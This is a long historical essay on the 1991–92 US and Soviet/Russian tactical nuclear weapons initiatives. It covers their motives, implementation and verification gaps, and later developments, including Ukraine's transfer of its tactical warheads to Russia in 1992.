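**Naval weapons.** The weapons withdrawn from sea included about 100 nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles on cruisers, destroyers and attack submarines, and about 400 bombs and depth bombs on aircraft carriers. The government also withdrew depth bombs for land-based patrol aircraft. It destroyed the older warheads and stored the rest, including all the Tomahawks, on American territory.

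The navy still had to be ready to take the stored weapons back. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told commanders several times in a secret telegram, summarised by the National Security Archive, that they would retain the ability to use these weapons, and he asked for plans to redeploy them. Polmar reported that defense officials expected redeployment to take perhaps days, while officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said it might take three weeks. Polmar doubted that the navy would keep the skills to do it quickly, because its staff and budget were shrinking. The United States kept the Tomahawk warheads in storage until after 2010.

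By the end of 1991 the United States had removed its tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The withdrawal went further than the speech, which promised to bring home ground-launched weapons from abroad but not the air force's bombs. If all tactical weapons left Korea, as Corin also reports, any bombs there must have left too.

The speech did not cut the aircraft bombs in Europe. Among air-delivered weapons, it cancelled only a planned short-range missile for fighter-bombers. The cut came in mid-October, when NATO's Nuclear Planning Group announced that it would greatly reduce the number of air-delivered weapons in Europe. According to press reports cited by Koch, the number of bombs would fall from about 1,400 to 700. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* also states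 that the initiatives did not cover the bombs.

Some accounts overstate what Bush's speech removed from Europe. The magazine article says nonstrategic weapons left bases there by mid-1992, and does not mention that hundreds of bombs stayed. Corin does mention them, but gives their number in July 1992 as 180, which is Handler's estimate for 2001. The October decision left about 700 bombs, so neither the speech nor the NATO meeting that followed it can explain the later fall to 180. The speech probably made it easier for the allies to accept the October cut, but the allies decided on it separately, and Bush had not offered it to Moscow.

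Apart from the bombs in Europe, the withdrawals were quick. By mid-1992, the ground-launched weapons had left Europe, and the naval weapons had left the ships and forward bases.

### Why Bush acted

Scowcroft said his proposal was mostly a response to problems with allies. After German unification, short-range missiles and artillery shells fired from Germany would have exploded on German soil. South Korea was suggesting that the United States remove its nuclear weapons, as part of an effort to engage North Korea. Scowcroft did not want to remove them from Korea alone, in case the North took it as the start of an American withdrawal. A worldwide announcement solved that problem. Several countries also disliked letting in warships that might carry nuclear weapons. New Zealand had barred visits by the US Navy because the Navy would not say which ships carried them, and Japan officially demanded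 that no nuclear-armed ships enter its harbours.

Scowcroft doesn't mention Soviet warheads when he sums up these reasons in the memoir. Because the tactical cuts were his idea, this is evidence that fear of losing control of the warheads wasn't the only motive. Elsewhere in the memoir, he and Bush do describe command and control as a real concern.

Powell had military reasons for proposing to Cheney in the spring of 1991 that the army give up nuclear artillery. The shells were trouble-prone, expensive to modernise and no longer necessary now that conventional weapons were so accurate. The 1991 war against Iraq had just shown how effective those weapons were. Many naval officers thought similarly about their own nuclear weapons, which complicated port visits, required burdensome procedures and were no longer the best weapons against submarines.

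Budget pressure helps explain the timing of Bush's announcement and his wish to look bold, but not why he removed the army's nuclear shells. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding two mobile intercontinental missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers, and Bush cancelled all three. Cheney put the lifetime savings at $20.2 billion, but he did not expect large savings soon, and these were mainly strategic programmes rather than tactical ones. Edward Warner, a Soviet specialist at the RAND Corporation, told the Los Angeles Times that Bush also used the speech to defend two expensive projects he wanted to keep, the B-2 bomber and missile defence.

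The evidence that Washington feared a loss of control over Soviet warheads is strongest for Bush's call for Moscow to reciprocate. Koch concludes that this fear was the main reason for the call, and that officials worried especially about short-range warheads. Evidence from the time supports this. The Los Angeles Times reported just after the speech that Bush had wanted quick action on short-range weapons because of possible instability in the republics. Cheney's fact sheets list weapon security and command and control as areas for cooperation with Moscow. In Moscow in early October, Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew told representatives of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan that Washington wanted the arsenal under central control, and that any republic trying to take control would lose "political access and leverage". By the end of that month, according to the National Security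 Council's *Tactical Systems Paper* (1991), senior officials wanted the group working on the initiative to consider broader policy on Soviet nuclear weapons as relations between Moscow and the republics changed.

In *Records on The President's Nuclear Initiative (PNI)*, archivists at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library also name concern about the Kremlin's control of its arsenal as a reason for the initiatives. But the wording closely follows the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, so this is probably the same judgement repeated rather than an independent finding from the files.

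The best reason to think the coup mattered is that Cheney and the service chiefs changed their position between the spring and September. When Powell proposed giving up nuclear artillery in the spring, Cheney, his under secretary Paul Wolfowitz and all four chiefs opposed it. The Warsaw Pact was finished and the war in Iraq was over, so two of the main military arguments for giving up the shells were already available. By September, after the coup and Bush's instruction, Cheney and the chiefs had accepted a much larger cut.

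This comparison cannot isolate the effect of fear, because the coup changed several things at once. It made the loss of Soviet warheads more likely, but it also weakened the Soviet Union as a military threat and gave Bush a reason to act while Gorbachev and Yeltsin, whom he knew, were in office. Once Bush had made his wishes clear, the Pentagon's objections mattered less, whatever his reasons. Fear probably made him hurry and address the offer to Moscow. The arguments of Scowcroft, Powell and the navy had more influence than fear on which American weapons he chose.

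### Would the weapons have gone anyway?

Sceptics argue that Bush only announced what would have happened anyway. The United States had already retired its nuclear land mines. In 1989 it had decided to dismantle the navy's nuclear anti-submarine rockets and the nuclear warheads for its Terrier anti-aircraft missiles. Polmar describes these weapons as too old, of doubtful effectiveness and close to the end of their shelf life. He says the same of some of the bombs Bush removed from aircraft carriers.

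The ground-launched weapons were also losing support. The army's existing 155 mm nuclear shell dated from the 1950s. In May 1990 Bush cancelled both the modernisation of nuclear shells in Europe and the missile that would have replaced Lance. That July NATO leaders met in London and called for all nuclear artillery to be removed from Europe. Allies had little interest in new weapons of this kind, and after the Warsaw Pact collapsed they began discussing whether to withdraw the old ones.

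But they had not agreed to withdraw them unconditionally. The London declaration covered only artillery, and only as part of an agreement with the Soviet Union. Negotiating one could have taken years, during which the Soviet Union might cease to exist. The opposition to Powell's proposal in the spring shows that the Pentagon was not going to scrap the shells on its own. Without the speech, the United States would probably still have got rid of its nuclear artillery and Lance warheads during the 1990s, but later, more slowly, and perhaps after using them as bargaining chips.

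The objection is weaker for the Tomahawks. They were modern weapons that the civilians in the Pentagon thought worth keeping, and Scowcroft had wanted to ban nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s, so Bush's decision to stop deploying them at sea did change policy. The objection also does not apply to timing. If Bush wanted Moscow to collect its warheads before the republics left, he needed to act in 1991, and a retirement in 1996 would have been too late.

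The American weapons were old, so the United States gave up little by offering to withdraw them, and the offer is weak evidence of how much Bush would have sacrificed to reduce the danger in the Soviet Union. It could still have been useful to Moscow. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association thought the naval cuts might help the Soviets do what Americans wanted and "what they think themselves they ought to do", which was to withdraw and destroy their own tactical weapons. A Soviet general could defend such a withdrawal more easily if the Americans were making one too, and the age of the American weapons hardly mattered for that purpose.

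### Giving up secure weapons to bring in insecure ones

The United States gave up weapons it held securely, partly to induce the Soviet Union to withdraw weapons that the Americans feared it might lose control of. This motive was unusual in arms control, where a government normally gives up weapons so that its adversary will have fewer to fire at it.

American custody had weaknesses. A former official told Koch of concerns that terrorists might attack ships carrying nuclear Tomahawks on deck. The cancelled replacement for the 155 mm shell would have had devices to prevent unauthorised use and a way to disable it on command, which suggests that the old shell had weaker protection. But nobody in Washington expected an American depot to end up in a foreign country, as Soviet depots were about to.

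For ground-launched weapons, Bush concentrated on the kinds that Moscow was most likely to lose, as he would have if fear for the security of Soviet warheads had determined the whole package. The United States was destroying its own nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. The Director of Central Intelligence's November 1991 paper estimated that removing the Soviet weapons of these two types would take most of the tactical warheads out of the republics other than Russia.

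Bush also called on Moscow to destroy weapons for which he could offer no matching cuts. These were its nuclear land mines, which the United States no longer had, and its warheads for land-based air defence missiles. The request is hard to justify if the aim was only equal cuts, but it makes sense as an attempt to collect every small warhead that might be near a new border. The scrapping of American ground-launched weapons is limited evidence of a fear of losing control, because these were the weapons the United States had the most independent reasons to scrap. Both that fear and military convenience favoured getting rid of them.

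Fear of losing control explains the naval cuts less well. Naval weapons can have made up only a small share of the tactical warheads outside Russia, and the American navy wanted easier port visits whatever happened in Ukraine. Before the Malta summit of 1989, some American officials had argued that eliminating tactical nuclear weapons at sea was in the American interest because they helped the weaker Soviet navy more. The naval cuts may still have helped as an inducement. Gorbachev had asked for naval arms control in 1988 and again at Malta, and the Americans had refused. Bartholomew now told the representatives of the four republics that the United States had conceded what the Soviet Union had long wanted. The concession was only partial, since Washington kept about half the warheads and made plans to send them back to sea.

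The withdrawal from South Korea had no obvious connection with Soviet custody. It fits Scowcroft's explanation almost completely.

The aircraft bombs are the clearest evidence that the fear of losing control had limited influence on Bush's request. They too were small enough to move, and the Director of Central Intelligence estimated that they made up about a quarter of the Soviet tactical stockpile, but Bush did not ask Moscow to collect or destroy the bombs of its tactical air forces. He would have had to offer the American bombs in Europe to make that request on equal terms, and neither Washington nor most of its allies would accept their complete removal. About 700 American bombs remained in Europe even after NATO's cut in October.

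## The Soviet and Russian replies, and what both sides carried out

Gorbachev replied on Soviet television on 5 October 1991, eight days after Bush's speech. He agreed to nearly everything Bush had asked for on tactical weapons and offered to go further if the United States did the same. Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, confirmed the pledges on 29 January 1992 and specified what fraction of the weapons the vaguer ones covered. Both governments withdrew most of the weapons within months. Destroying them took more than a decade, and outsiders have never been able to check how many Russia destroyed.

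### What Gorbachev and Yeltsin promised

| Class | Gorbachev, whatever Washington did | Gorbachev, if Washington did the same | Yeltsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines | destroy all | no further offer | confirmed |
| Warheads for air defence missiles | move to central storage, destroy some | no further offer | destroy half |
| Naval weapons | take off ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; store them, destroy some | destroy all | destroy a third |
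| Weapons for tactical aircraft | nothing | take away from combat units and move to central storage | destroy half; store the other half if Washington did the same |

Analysts working for the Director of Central Intelligence estimated in November 1991 that Gorbachev's unconditional steps would destroy between 4,000 and 9,000 warheads, more than half of what they believed the Soviet tactical stockpile to be. Another 1,300 to 2,800 naval warheads would be removed from the fleet and stored or destroyed. Together, these steps would affect almost 75% of the stockpile. The army would have no nuclear weapons left, and the navy would need more time to arm its ships with them. Gorbachev's conditional offers covered the rest of the stockpile, including 2,000 to 3,500 weapons for tactical aircraft.

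Washington did not take up the conditional offers. Bartholomew, the under secretary of state, was already in Moscow when Gorbachev spoke, and he met Deputy Foreign Minister Alexei Obukhov the next day. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991), Obukhov asked whether the two countries might eliminate all their naval tactical weapons. Bartholomew replied that the United States considered the whole world when deciding what its navy needed, and that keeping some of these weapons would help stability. Obukhov then raised the aircraft weapons. Bartholomew said he found that idea intriguing, but the Pentagon would receive it "without much joy" because the American bombs were needed in Europe.

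Bush had not asked Moscow to collect its aircraft bombs, but Moscow offered to do so if the United States did the same. Some officials in Washington liked the idea because the Soviet bombs would probably be under better control in a depot far from their aircraft. But the United States would have had to move its own bombs away from their air bases, and the Director of Central Intelligence's analysts expected most NATO governments to resist further cuts in those. A government whose main concern was loose warheads would have accepted, but the United States refused. The refusal turned out to do little harm because Yeltsin promised four months later to destroy half the aircraft weapons unilaterally, though nobody in Washington could have counted on that in October.

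### Why Gorbachev agreed so quickly

The American analysts judged that military considerations were probably not Gorbachev's main reason. They thought he needed a generous political answer to Bush and, like his officials, was worried about the security of warheads in the republics. The Director of Central Intelligence's paper also describes a separate motive. Moscow's central government was losing its functions to the republics one by one, but only it could conduct nuclear talks with Washington. Soviet officials "almost certainly" welcomed Bush's offer as a way to curb the republics' nuclear ambitions. The analysts believed that even without the offer, the centre would have used the prospect of such talks as an argument for keeping the weapons.

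Gorbachev's pledge to destroy all Soviet nuclear shells and short-range missile warheads supports this reading. Until the autumn of 1991 Moscow had been reluctant to destroy them all, because it had far more of them than NATO did and hoped to trade them for cuts in Western nuclear-capable aircraft. Gorbachev made the pledge without getting those cuts in return. The analysts suggested that he did so partly for the benefit of Ukraine and Kazakhstan, whose leaders resented the idea of Russia acquiring every warhead and might more readily give up weapons that Moscow had promised to destroy.

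Sokov and Potter also treat control of the weapons as the main Soviet motive, but they place the danger in Central Asia and the Caucasus. By October 1991 the army had already removed the weapons from the Caucasus and was finishing in Central Asia, so the thousands of warheads still in Ukraine and Belarus better explain the urgency. Sokov was working in the Soviet foreign ministry then, so his general judgement carries some weight. The American analysts were inferring Soviet motives from outside, within two months of the event, and Washington's own worries may have influenced their conclusions.

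Soviet officials did not admit to any such fear in the talks. On 7 October the Americans asked for talks on preventing unauthorised use of strategic weapons. Obukhov answered that the Soviet system already guaranteed against it and that a civilian headed it, as in the American system. *Record of the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991), the minutes for that day, shows that he offered only to recommend the subject to his superiors. He was more willing to discuss safe ways of storing, transporting and dismantling warheads, which Gorbachev himself had proposed. Few officials would tell a foreign delegation that their government might lose control of its nuclear weapons, so the denial is weak evidence of what they believed.

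The Soviet Union also no longer had the alliance, forward bases or doctrine for the offensive that its tactical nuclear weapons were meant to support. Soviet theorists had argued since the mid-1980s that new conventional weapons could serve the same purpose with less risk of escalation. This helps explain why the General Staff could accept the cuts, but not why Gorbachev announced them within eight days.

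Sokov and Potter think that saving money mattered even more to Moscow than to Washington. A Soviet estimate dated 19 October 1991, *Reference on expected reductions of defense allocations* (1991), put the net saving from Gorbachev's whole package at about 11 billion roubles. But getting rid of tactical weapons would save 1,758 million roubles and cost 960 million, a net saving of 798 million, or only about 7% of the total. The larger savings came from other parts of the speech, including cuts in strategic programmes and a reduction of 700,000 in the armed forces. The estimate also came two weeks after the speech, so officials may have worked out the savings only after Gorbachev had decided.

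The remaining possible motives are the fear of losing the warheads and the wish to reassert the centre's authority. Both were reasons for the same actions in October 1991, and nothing in the record clearly distinguishes them. Even a Soviet leader who cared only about his own position would have wanted the shells out of Ukraine.

### Arbatov's objection

On the Russian side, Alexei Arbatov argued in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to dismantle would have become obsolete, and that Russia would have dismantled them anyway. Corin reports this as one of the main arguments against giving the initiatives much credit. Sceptics made a similar argument about Bush's old artillery shells.

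Some evidence suggests that Russia destroyed its tactical weapons because they were old rather than because it had promised to. According to Handler, General Igor Valynkin of the 12th Main Directorate told a parliamentary committee in late 1996 that the depots were overloaded, partly with warheads past their service lives. Russia also went on destroying tactical weapons after it had stopped regarding the pledges as binding.

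However, a government can replace old warheads if it still wants them, and Sokov and Potter think that Russia soon would have. They write that by the mid-1990s Moscow had come to see tactical weapons much as NATO had during the Cold War, as an answer to stronger conventional forces. They conclude that the initiatives could not have succeeded a few years earlier or later. If they are right, the pledges came when Russia was willing to give up whole classes of weapon, and by 1996 it might have modernised some of them instead.

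Arbatov's argument also concerns the destruction of the warheads, but their location was the urgent matter in 1991. An obsolete shell left in a Ukrainian depot would have been in an independent Ukraine by Christmas. Gorbachev's promise to withdraw and destroy such shells gave the army a reason to remove them that the republics could accept, regardless of their remaining service life.

### Fast withdrawal, slow destruction

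Gorbachev gave Bush a timetable on 29 October 1991, a copy of which survives in the papers of his foreign policy adviser, Chernyaev (1991), in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*. The navy would need eight or nine months to bring its weapons ashore, about as long as the American navy. Destruction would take much longer:

- **naval weapons:** 1995
- **air defence warheads:** 1996
- **nuclear mines:** 1998
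- **artillery shells and short-range missile warheads:** 2000

This order is nearly the reverse of what the fear of theft would suggest. The shells, missile warheads and mines worried people most in 1991, but they came last, probably in part because there were thousands of shells and missile warheads to take apart. Many of the warheads would still exist for most of the 1990s, so the protection had to come from moving them.

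In the spring of 1992, as the last tactical weapons were arriving in Russia, General Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate reportedly said that every storage facility was full. Handler cites one group of Russian analysts who put the load in the rear depots at 135% to 220% of nominal capacity, and another unofficial estimate of 118% to 207%. Handler thought Russia was well able to dismantle 2,000 warheads a year, which would have relieved the crowding, but he doubted that it had kept up that rate. In 1996 Valynkin complained that the dismantling plans were behind schedule. The withdrawals had replaced many scattered stocks with fewer, overfull ones, but this still improved control because the central government's soldiers guarded the depots in Russia.

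The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992. It planned to destroy the weapons by 1998, but postponed the date twice and finished in 2003. Sokov and Potter attribute the delays mainly to money and to American plants' limited capacity to dismantle warheads.

Russia's progress has to be judged from official statements, which do not agree very well. In 2000 its delegation told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that Russia had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives and that its naval weapons were off surface ships and attack submarines. In April 2004, at a preparatory meeting for the next such conference, another Russian delegation said that tactical weapons had been cut by 75% and that the work was "almost complete". The work on warheads for the ground forces was still unfinished. Six months later a foreign ministry spokesman called the pledges a gesture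 of goodwill and denied that they obliged Russia to do anything.

Russia continued the destruction after that October statement, although the statement looks like a repudiation. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, the head of the 12th Main Directorate, announced that Russia had eliminated the last warheads for ground-launched weapons. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia most likely completed the destruction two or three years after declaring itself free not to. The evidence for that is the general's statement. The US State Department had complained in June 2005 that Moscow would not publicly state how far it had got with artillery shells, mines, air defence warheads or naval aircraft weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that by 2017 the department's annual compliance report no longer included the complaint.

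### Seventy-five per cent of what?

Neither government ever said how many tactical weapons it had in 1991, so there is no official starting figure for Russia's 75% cut. Verkhovtsev added in 2007 that the pledges had required a cut of only 64%, and that Russia had therefore done more than it promised.

The outside estimates given earlier make the general's 64% plausible. Arbatov's figures for 1991 include 6,700 shells, short-range missile warheads and mines, all of which Gorbachev had promised to destroy. Yeltsin's pledges add half of the 3,000 air defence warheads, half of the 7,000 aircraft weapons and a third of the 5,000 naval weapons. That makes about 13,370 out of 21,700, or 62%. The lower estimate by Norris and Arkin gives about 9,330 out of 15,000, which is also 62%. Because the general's figure fits two stockpiles that differ by 6,700 warheads, Western governments could learn little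 from the percentages. A cut of 75% would leave about 5,400 warheads by Arbatov's count and 3,750 by the other. That difference is about the size of the entire American tactical stockpile in 2001, which Handler estimated at 1,670.

Verkhovtsev's figures for the separate services raise another doubt. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that Russia had removed all the ground forces' weapons and cut those of the missile defence troops by 60%, those of the air force by 50% and those on nuclear submarines by 30%. Applied to either estimate, these cuts come to 62% or 63% of the total, which is close to what Russia had promised but well short of the 75% it said it had achieved. He may have been repeating the commitments, or the services may have retired other weapons that he didn't mention.

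American figures were better but still inconsistent. Handler found that the United States had pledged to destroy its 850 Lance warheads, yet by 1997 documents released under the Freedom of Information Act showed that it had dismantled 1,170. Corin cites this as an example of how hard it is to audit even the more open of the two countries.

The lack of inspection was partly an American choice. Bartholomew told Obukhov that Washington did not want to negotiate over measures each side was taking unilaterally. He promised to inform Moscow regularly about the schedule and methods of destruction, and assumed that Moscow would do the same. Sokov and Potter point out that Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the Americans were not ready for them, and then the Soviet Union ceased to exist. From 1997 until the Kosovo war in 1999, the two sides exchanged percentages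 through a new council between NATO and Russia.

Delay in agreeing on inspections made verification harder. Handler noted in 1999 that if Russia dismantled its warheads quickly, most would be gone before anyone agreed on inspections, and nobody could verify how many there had been. If it worked slowly, it would have to open thousands of dismantlings to inspection in return for access to a few hundred American ones, and would probably refuse.

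The lack of inspections did less damage than it would have done to an ordinary arms treaty, because the United States was scrapping weapons its army no longer wanted and had no reason to stop if Russia fell behind. In 1991 and 1992 it cared most about getting the warheads out of the republics, and worried less about whether a Russian depot held more old shells than Moscow admitted. But the lack of inspections did reduce confidence in any later attempt to limit the remaining weapons, since negotiators would have had to begin by arguing over how many there were. In 2012 the analyst Igor Sutyagin put Russia's active tactical stockpile at 1,000, while other independent estimates for the early 2000s were about 2,000, or 5,000 with retired weapons awaiting destruction. The Arms Control Association gave about 1,850 for 2017.

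### Two meanings of central storage

Both presidents had promised to put weapons in central storage, but neither defined the term. The Americans meant depots far from the bases where ships and aircraft could load the weapons. The Russians meant any depot run by the 12th Main Directorate. Sokov and Potter note that such a depot could be inside a naval base whose ships could carry the warheads.

The difference should not have surprised Washington. Within two months of Gorbachev's speech, analysts working for the Director of Central Intelligence had written that they did not know whether he meant to store the warheads in the 28 national depots, or whether those depots had enough room. Storage there would put most units a long way from their warheads, but with storage elsewhere a ship might be only an hour away.

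Russia announced in 2005 that all its tactical weapons were in "central storage facilities of the Ministry of Defense". This was true in the Russian sense of central storage, but possibly not in the American sense. Verkhovtsev said two years later that Russia no longer deployed such weapons at sea but could do so if necessary. American commanders had kept the same option for their stored Tomahawks, though those were on American soil, an ocean away.

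How much this matters depends on the danger. If the concern is how fast the other navy could rearm, distance is almost all that matters. Against a mutinous crew, or an officer tempted to sell a warhead, a separate guard force provides much of the protection even when the depot is beside the pier. If a republic claims the depots on its soil, the weapons are protected only if they are stored on the Russian side of the border. The dispute over central storage was therefore mostly about readiness for war and did not address the main custody problem of 1991, with one possible exception. Later reports say the navy and air force ran their own depots until 1998. If that is right, weapons that Russia left in those depots were not in central storage, even by its own definition, until the 12th Main Directorate took over the depots.

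### The missing suitcase bombs

Alexander Lebed, a retired general, made the most alarming claim about the Soviet stockpile. In 1996, as secretary of Russia's Security Council, he had set up the commission to check records against weapons. In 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that Russia could not find 84 of its 132 portable nuclear devices, which newspapers called suitcase bombs. That September, he said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that more than 100 out of 250 were missing. The Russian government denied losing any.

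Portable weapons of some kind probably existed. The Director of Central Intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 200 nuclear mines, counting both a man-portable type and one so large that troops needed engineering equipment to put it in place. Lebed's second figure, 250 portable devices, is above that range even without the large mines. It would fit within Arbatov's estimate of 700 mines, so the comparison cannot settle whether Lebed's figure was right. But his total nearly doubled within a few months, so he was not reading it from an inventory.

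Lebed had also lost access to the files when Yeltsin dismissed him in October 1996, a few months after appointing him, and he may have been describing a count that was still under way. Crews had kept careless records during the withdrawals, so an unfinished count would have shown many gaps, most of them only in the paperwork. Vladimir Denisov, the official who reported in 2004 that everything matched, had headed the commission.

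Alexei Yablokov, a former adviser to Yeltsin, maintained that the devices had been made for the KGB, the Soviet security service, and had never been in the defence ministry's records. If so, a commission that checked the ministry's weapons against those records would not have noticed that the devices were missing. No one has produced documents or a device to support this claim. Sokov, who studied the affair, considered a loss unlikely. He added that small warheads need regular maintenance, so one stolen in the early 1990s would by now give a very low yield or none.

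It is hard to believe that a stolen weapon would stay hidden for 35 years without being sold or used. The episode is better evidence that the warhead records were poor than that warheads were missing. Five years after the withdrawals, a former secretary of the Security Council said on television that a hundred nuclear weapons had vanished, and his government had no agreed figures to prove him wrong.

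### What has lasted to 2026

American presidents tried the same method twice more after 1992. In 2001 George W. Bush offered Vladimir Putin deep cuts in strategic weapons without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to the numbers but wanted a treaty, and got a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration lowering the limit on strategic warheads by about a third, and Moscow turned it down. Sokov and Potter explain that Russia distrusts informal arrangements, and that many Russian experts thought even the short treaty was a mistake.

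The American side of the 1991 bargain grew firmer for a while. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to retire the nuclear Tomahawks that had been in storage since 1992, which removed the weapon the navy would most likely have taken back to sea. In 2018, however, the Trump administration called for a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, but Congress kept paying for it and wrote into the defence act for 2024 that it should be operational by September 2034. As of December 2026 the missile is still in development, so no American ship is carrying one. Bush had promised only to keep such weapons off ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances, so the United States would break that promise by sending the missile on routine patrols, but not by building it.

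In February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry surprised observers by stating that the pledges "remain fully relevant for us today". More than thirteen years earlier, it had called them mere goodwill. The ministry was responding to a new American nuclear policy document and gave no other reason for the statement. This is still the clearest Russian statement in favour of the pledges, but Russia's conduct since then has been hard to reconcile with it.

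In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. The last Soviet tactical weapons had left Belarus in 1992. Satellite pictures show a newly fortified depot near the town of Asipovichy but cannot show what is inside the bunkers. Russia says it keeps custody of the warheads, as the United States does of its bombs in Europe. None of the pledges of 1991 and 1992 expressly forbade Russia to base weapons abroad, but the deployment ended the arrangement Russia had described in 2005, in which all its tactical weapons were on its own territory.

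The choice of launcher is a more direct breach. Putin said that Belarus had received Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads about 500 km. In May 2024 the Russian defence ministry announced exercises in which its own Iskander crews practised collecting training warheads and fitting them. In 1991 Bartholomew asked Obukhov whether the Soviet Union would have no nuclear warheads left for ground-launched missiles of less than intercontinental range, and Obukhov said yes. Either Russia kept some of the warheads that Verkhovtsev said it had eliminated, or it has since made new ones, and outsiders cannot tell which because there was no baseline or inspection.

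The scale is nonetheless much smaller than in 1991. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in late 2024 that several dozen warheads were in Belarus, and Russia's armed forces were then under firm central command. In 1991, Ukraine and Belarus together had thousands, in depots whose guards did not know which state they would be serving by the new year.

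## Ukraine's tactical weapons, 1991 to 1992

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had more tactical nuclear weapons on its soil than any republic except Russia. Trains carried them to Russia over the following months, stopping for nearly eight weeks while Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, demanded proof that Russia was destroying them. The last left on the night of 5 May 1992. Ukraine's strategic weapons stayed until 1996.

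No government published a count of the tactical warheads. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022), which draws on archives and interviews in the former Soviet republics, puts the number at about 2,600. *American-Ukrainian Nuclear Relations* (Popadiuk 1996), by the first American ambassador to independent Ukraine, gives about 3,000. The broadcaster RFE/RL gives 2,800 to 4,200 without a source, so the other two estimates are better supported.

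### The agreement at Alma-Ata

On 21 December 1991, at the Alma-Ata (now Almaty) meeting that enlarged the Commonwealth of Independent States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a separate agreement on nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would send all their tactical weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992, and Russia would dismantle them "under joint supervision". Ukraine and Belarus also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

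Popadiuk writes that all four leaders had to agree to any use of a nuclear weapon. But according to Budjeryn, the authority to launch belonged to Yeltsin and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the Commonwealth's joint armed forces. Ukraine had no device that could block a launch. The following April, the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told Kravchuk's defence council that nobody could add one without Russia's consent.

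Kravchuk had his own reasons to sign. The 1986 Chernobyl accident had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Leaders of the independence movement also thought that Ukraine could not break away from Moscow while Moscow commanded nuclear forces on Ukrainian territory, and Budjeryn believes that this reasoning guided Kravchuk. Ukraine also wanted recognition from the NATO governments, which had made clear that they expected it to give up the weapons.

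### Kravchuk stops the shipments

The Moscow newspaper *Izvestiya* dated the halt in withdrawals to 23 February, in an article translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government collection of foreign press reports. On 27 February, Kravchuk told Bush by telephone that Ukraine would meet its goal of withdrawing all the tactical weapons. If *Izvestiya* was right, the trains had already stopped by then. About half the weapons had left by early March, according to Commonwealth officials cited by De Andreis and Calogero. Kravchuk announced the suspension publicly on 12 March.

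Kravchuk said he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads, and his government worried that they might end up in the wrong hands. Gorbachev had promised to destroy many of these weapons, and Kravchuk was asking for evidence that Russia was doing so. His complaint seems to have been accurate, since General Zelentsov of the 12th Main Directorate said on 6 May that destruction of the tactical weapons would begin in about four weeks.

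Kravchuk was also in dispute with Moscow over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and on 13 February six bombers had flown from a Ukrainian base to Russia and never returned. Budjeryn writes that American officials correctly judged that he wanted leverage over Russia and security guarantees from the West, and did not want to keep the weapons. He could also have distrusted Russia over the warheads, since his government already distrusted it over the fleet.

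Ukraine's position was hard to follow from outside. In mid-March, reports from Moscow said Kravchuk had backed down after a phone call with Yeltsin. Kravchuk's chief administrator called the claim "a bright-yellow canard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Switches Signals Again on Nuclear Weapons*. A foreign ministry official said the weapons would still leave by 1 July, but only if Russia was going to dismantle them.

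Parliament went further on 9 April. Its resolution, printed in full in an earlier issue of JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), advised against sending any more tactical weapons until an international system for checking their destruction was working, with Ukraine taking part. Parliament also wanted assurance that Russia would not reuse the nuclear material in new weapons or export it, and told the government to submit the Alma-Ata agreement for ratification. About half the weapons had already left under that agreement, which parliament had not yet approved.

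### American pressure and the April accord

Secretary of State James Baker warned that giving economic aid to the former Soviet republics would be difficult if they did not keep their nuclear commitments. *Izvestiya* reported that Washington had directly linked aid for Ukraine to the weapons. Popadiuk denies this. He writes that the officials who prepared Kravchuk's visit to Washington in May never discussed such a link, and that on 8 April, during the suspension, the administration certified Ukraine as eligible for American money to dismantle its weapons.

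He may well be right about the meetings, but the Ukrainians had not attended them and had heard Baker's warning. While a group of American officials was in Kyiv, Foreign Minister Anatoliy Zlenko announced that shipments would resume within days. A Russian newspaper presumed that this was a condition of Kravchuk's invitation to the White House. Nothing confirms this, but even without such a condition, the visit gave Kravchuk a reason to settle the matter by early May.

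Budjeryn dates the accord between Kravchuk and Yeltsin to 10 April, and Popadiuk to 16 April. The later date is more convincing. A Russian deputy foreign minister said at the time that Kravchuk had signed the text and sent it back to Moscow, where Yeltsin signed it on 16 April. One of Kravchuk's advisers said the shipments resumed the next day. That same day, Kravchuk's press office said it did not know that anyone had signed an agreement.

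The accord kept the 1 July deadline and created a joint commission to monitor the transfer and dismantling, which addressed Kravchuk's original complaint, at least on paper. But parliament's main condition had been international monitoring, and the accord provided for monitoring only by Russia and Ukraine. Kravchuk resumed the shipments anyway, eight days after parliament's resolution.

### The last train

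According to *Izvestiya*, about ten representatives of the Ukrainian defence ministry, who had previously maintained nuclear munitions, supervised the loading of four trains. The last train crossed the border at 1:30 a.m. on 6 May, eight weeks before the deadline. If half the weapons had remained in Ukraine, the crews moved between 1,300 and 2,100 warheads in less than three weeks.

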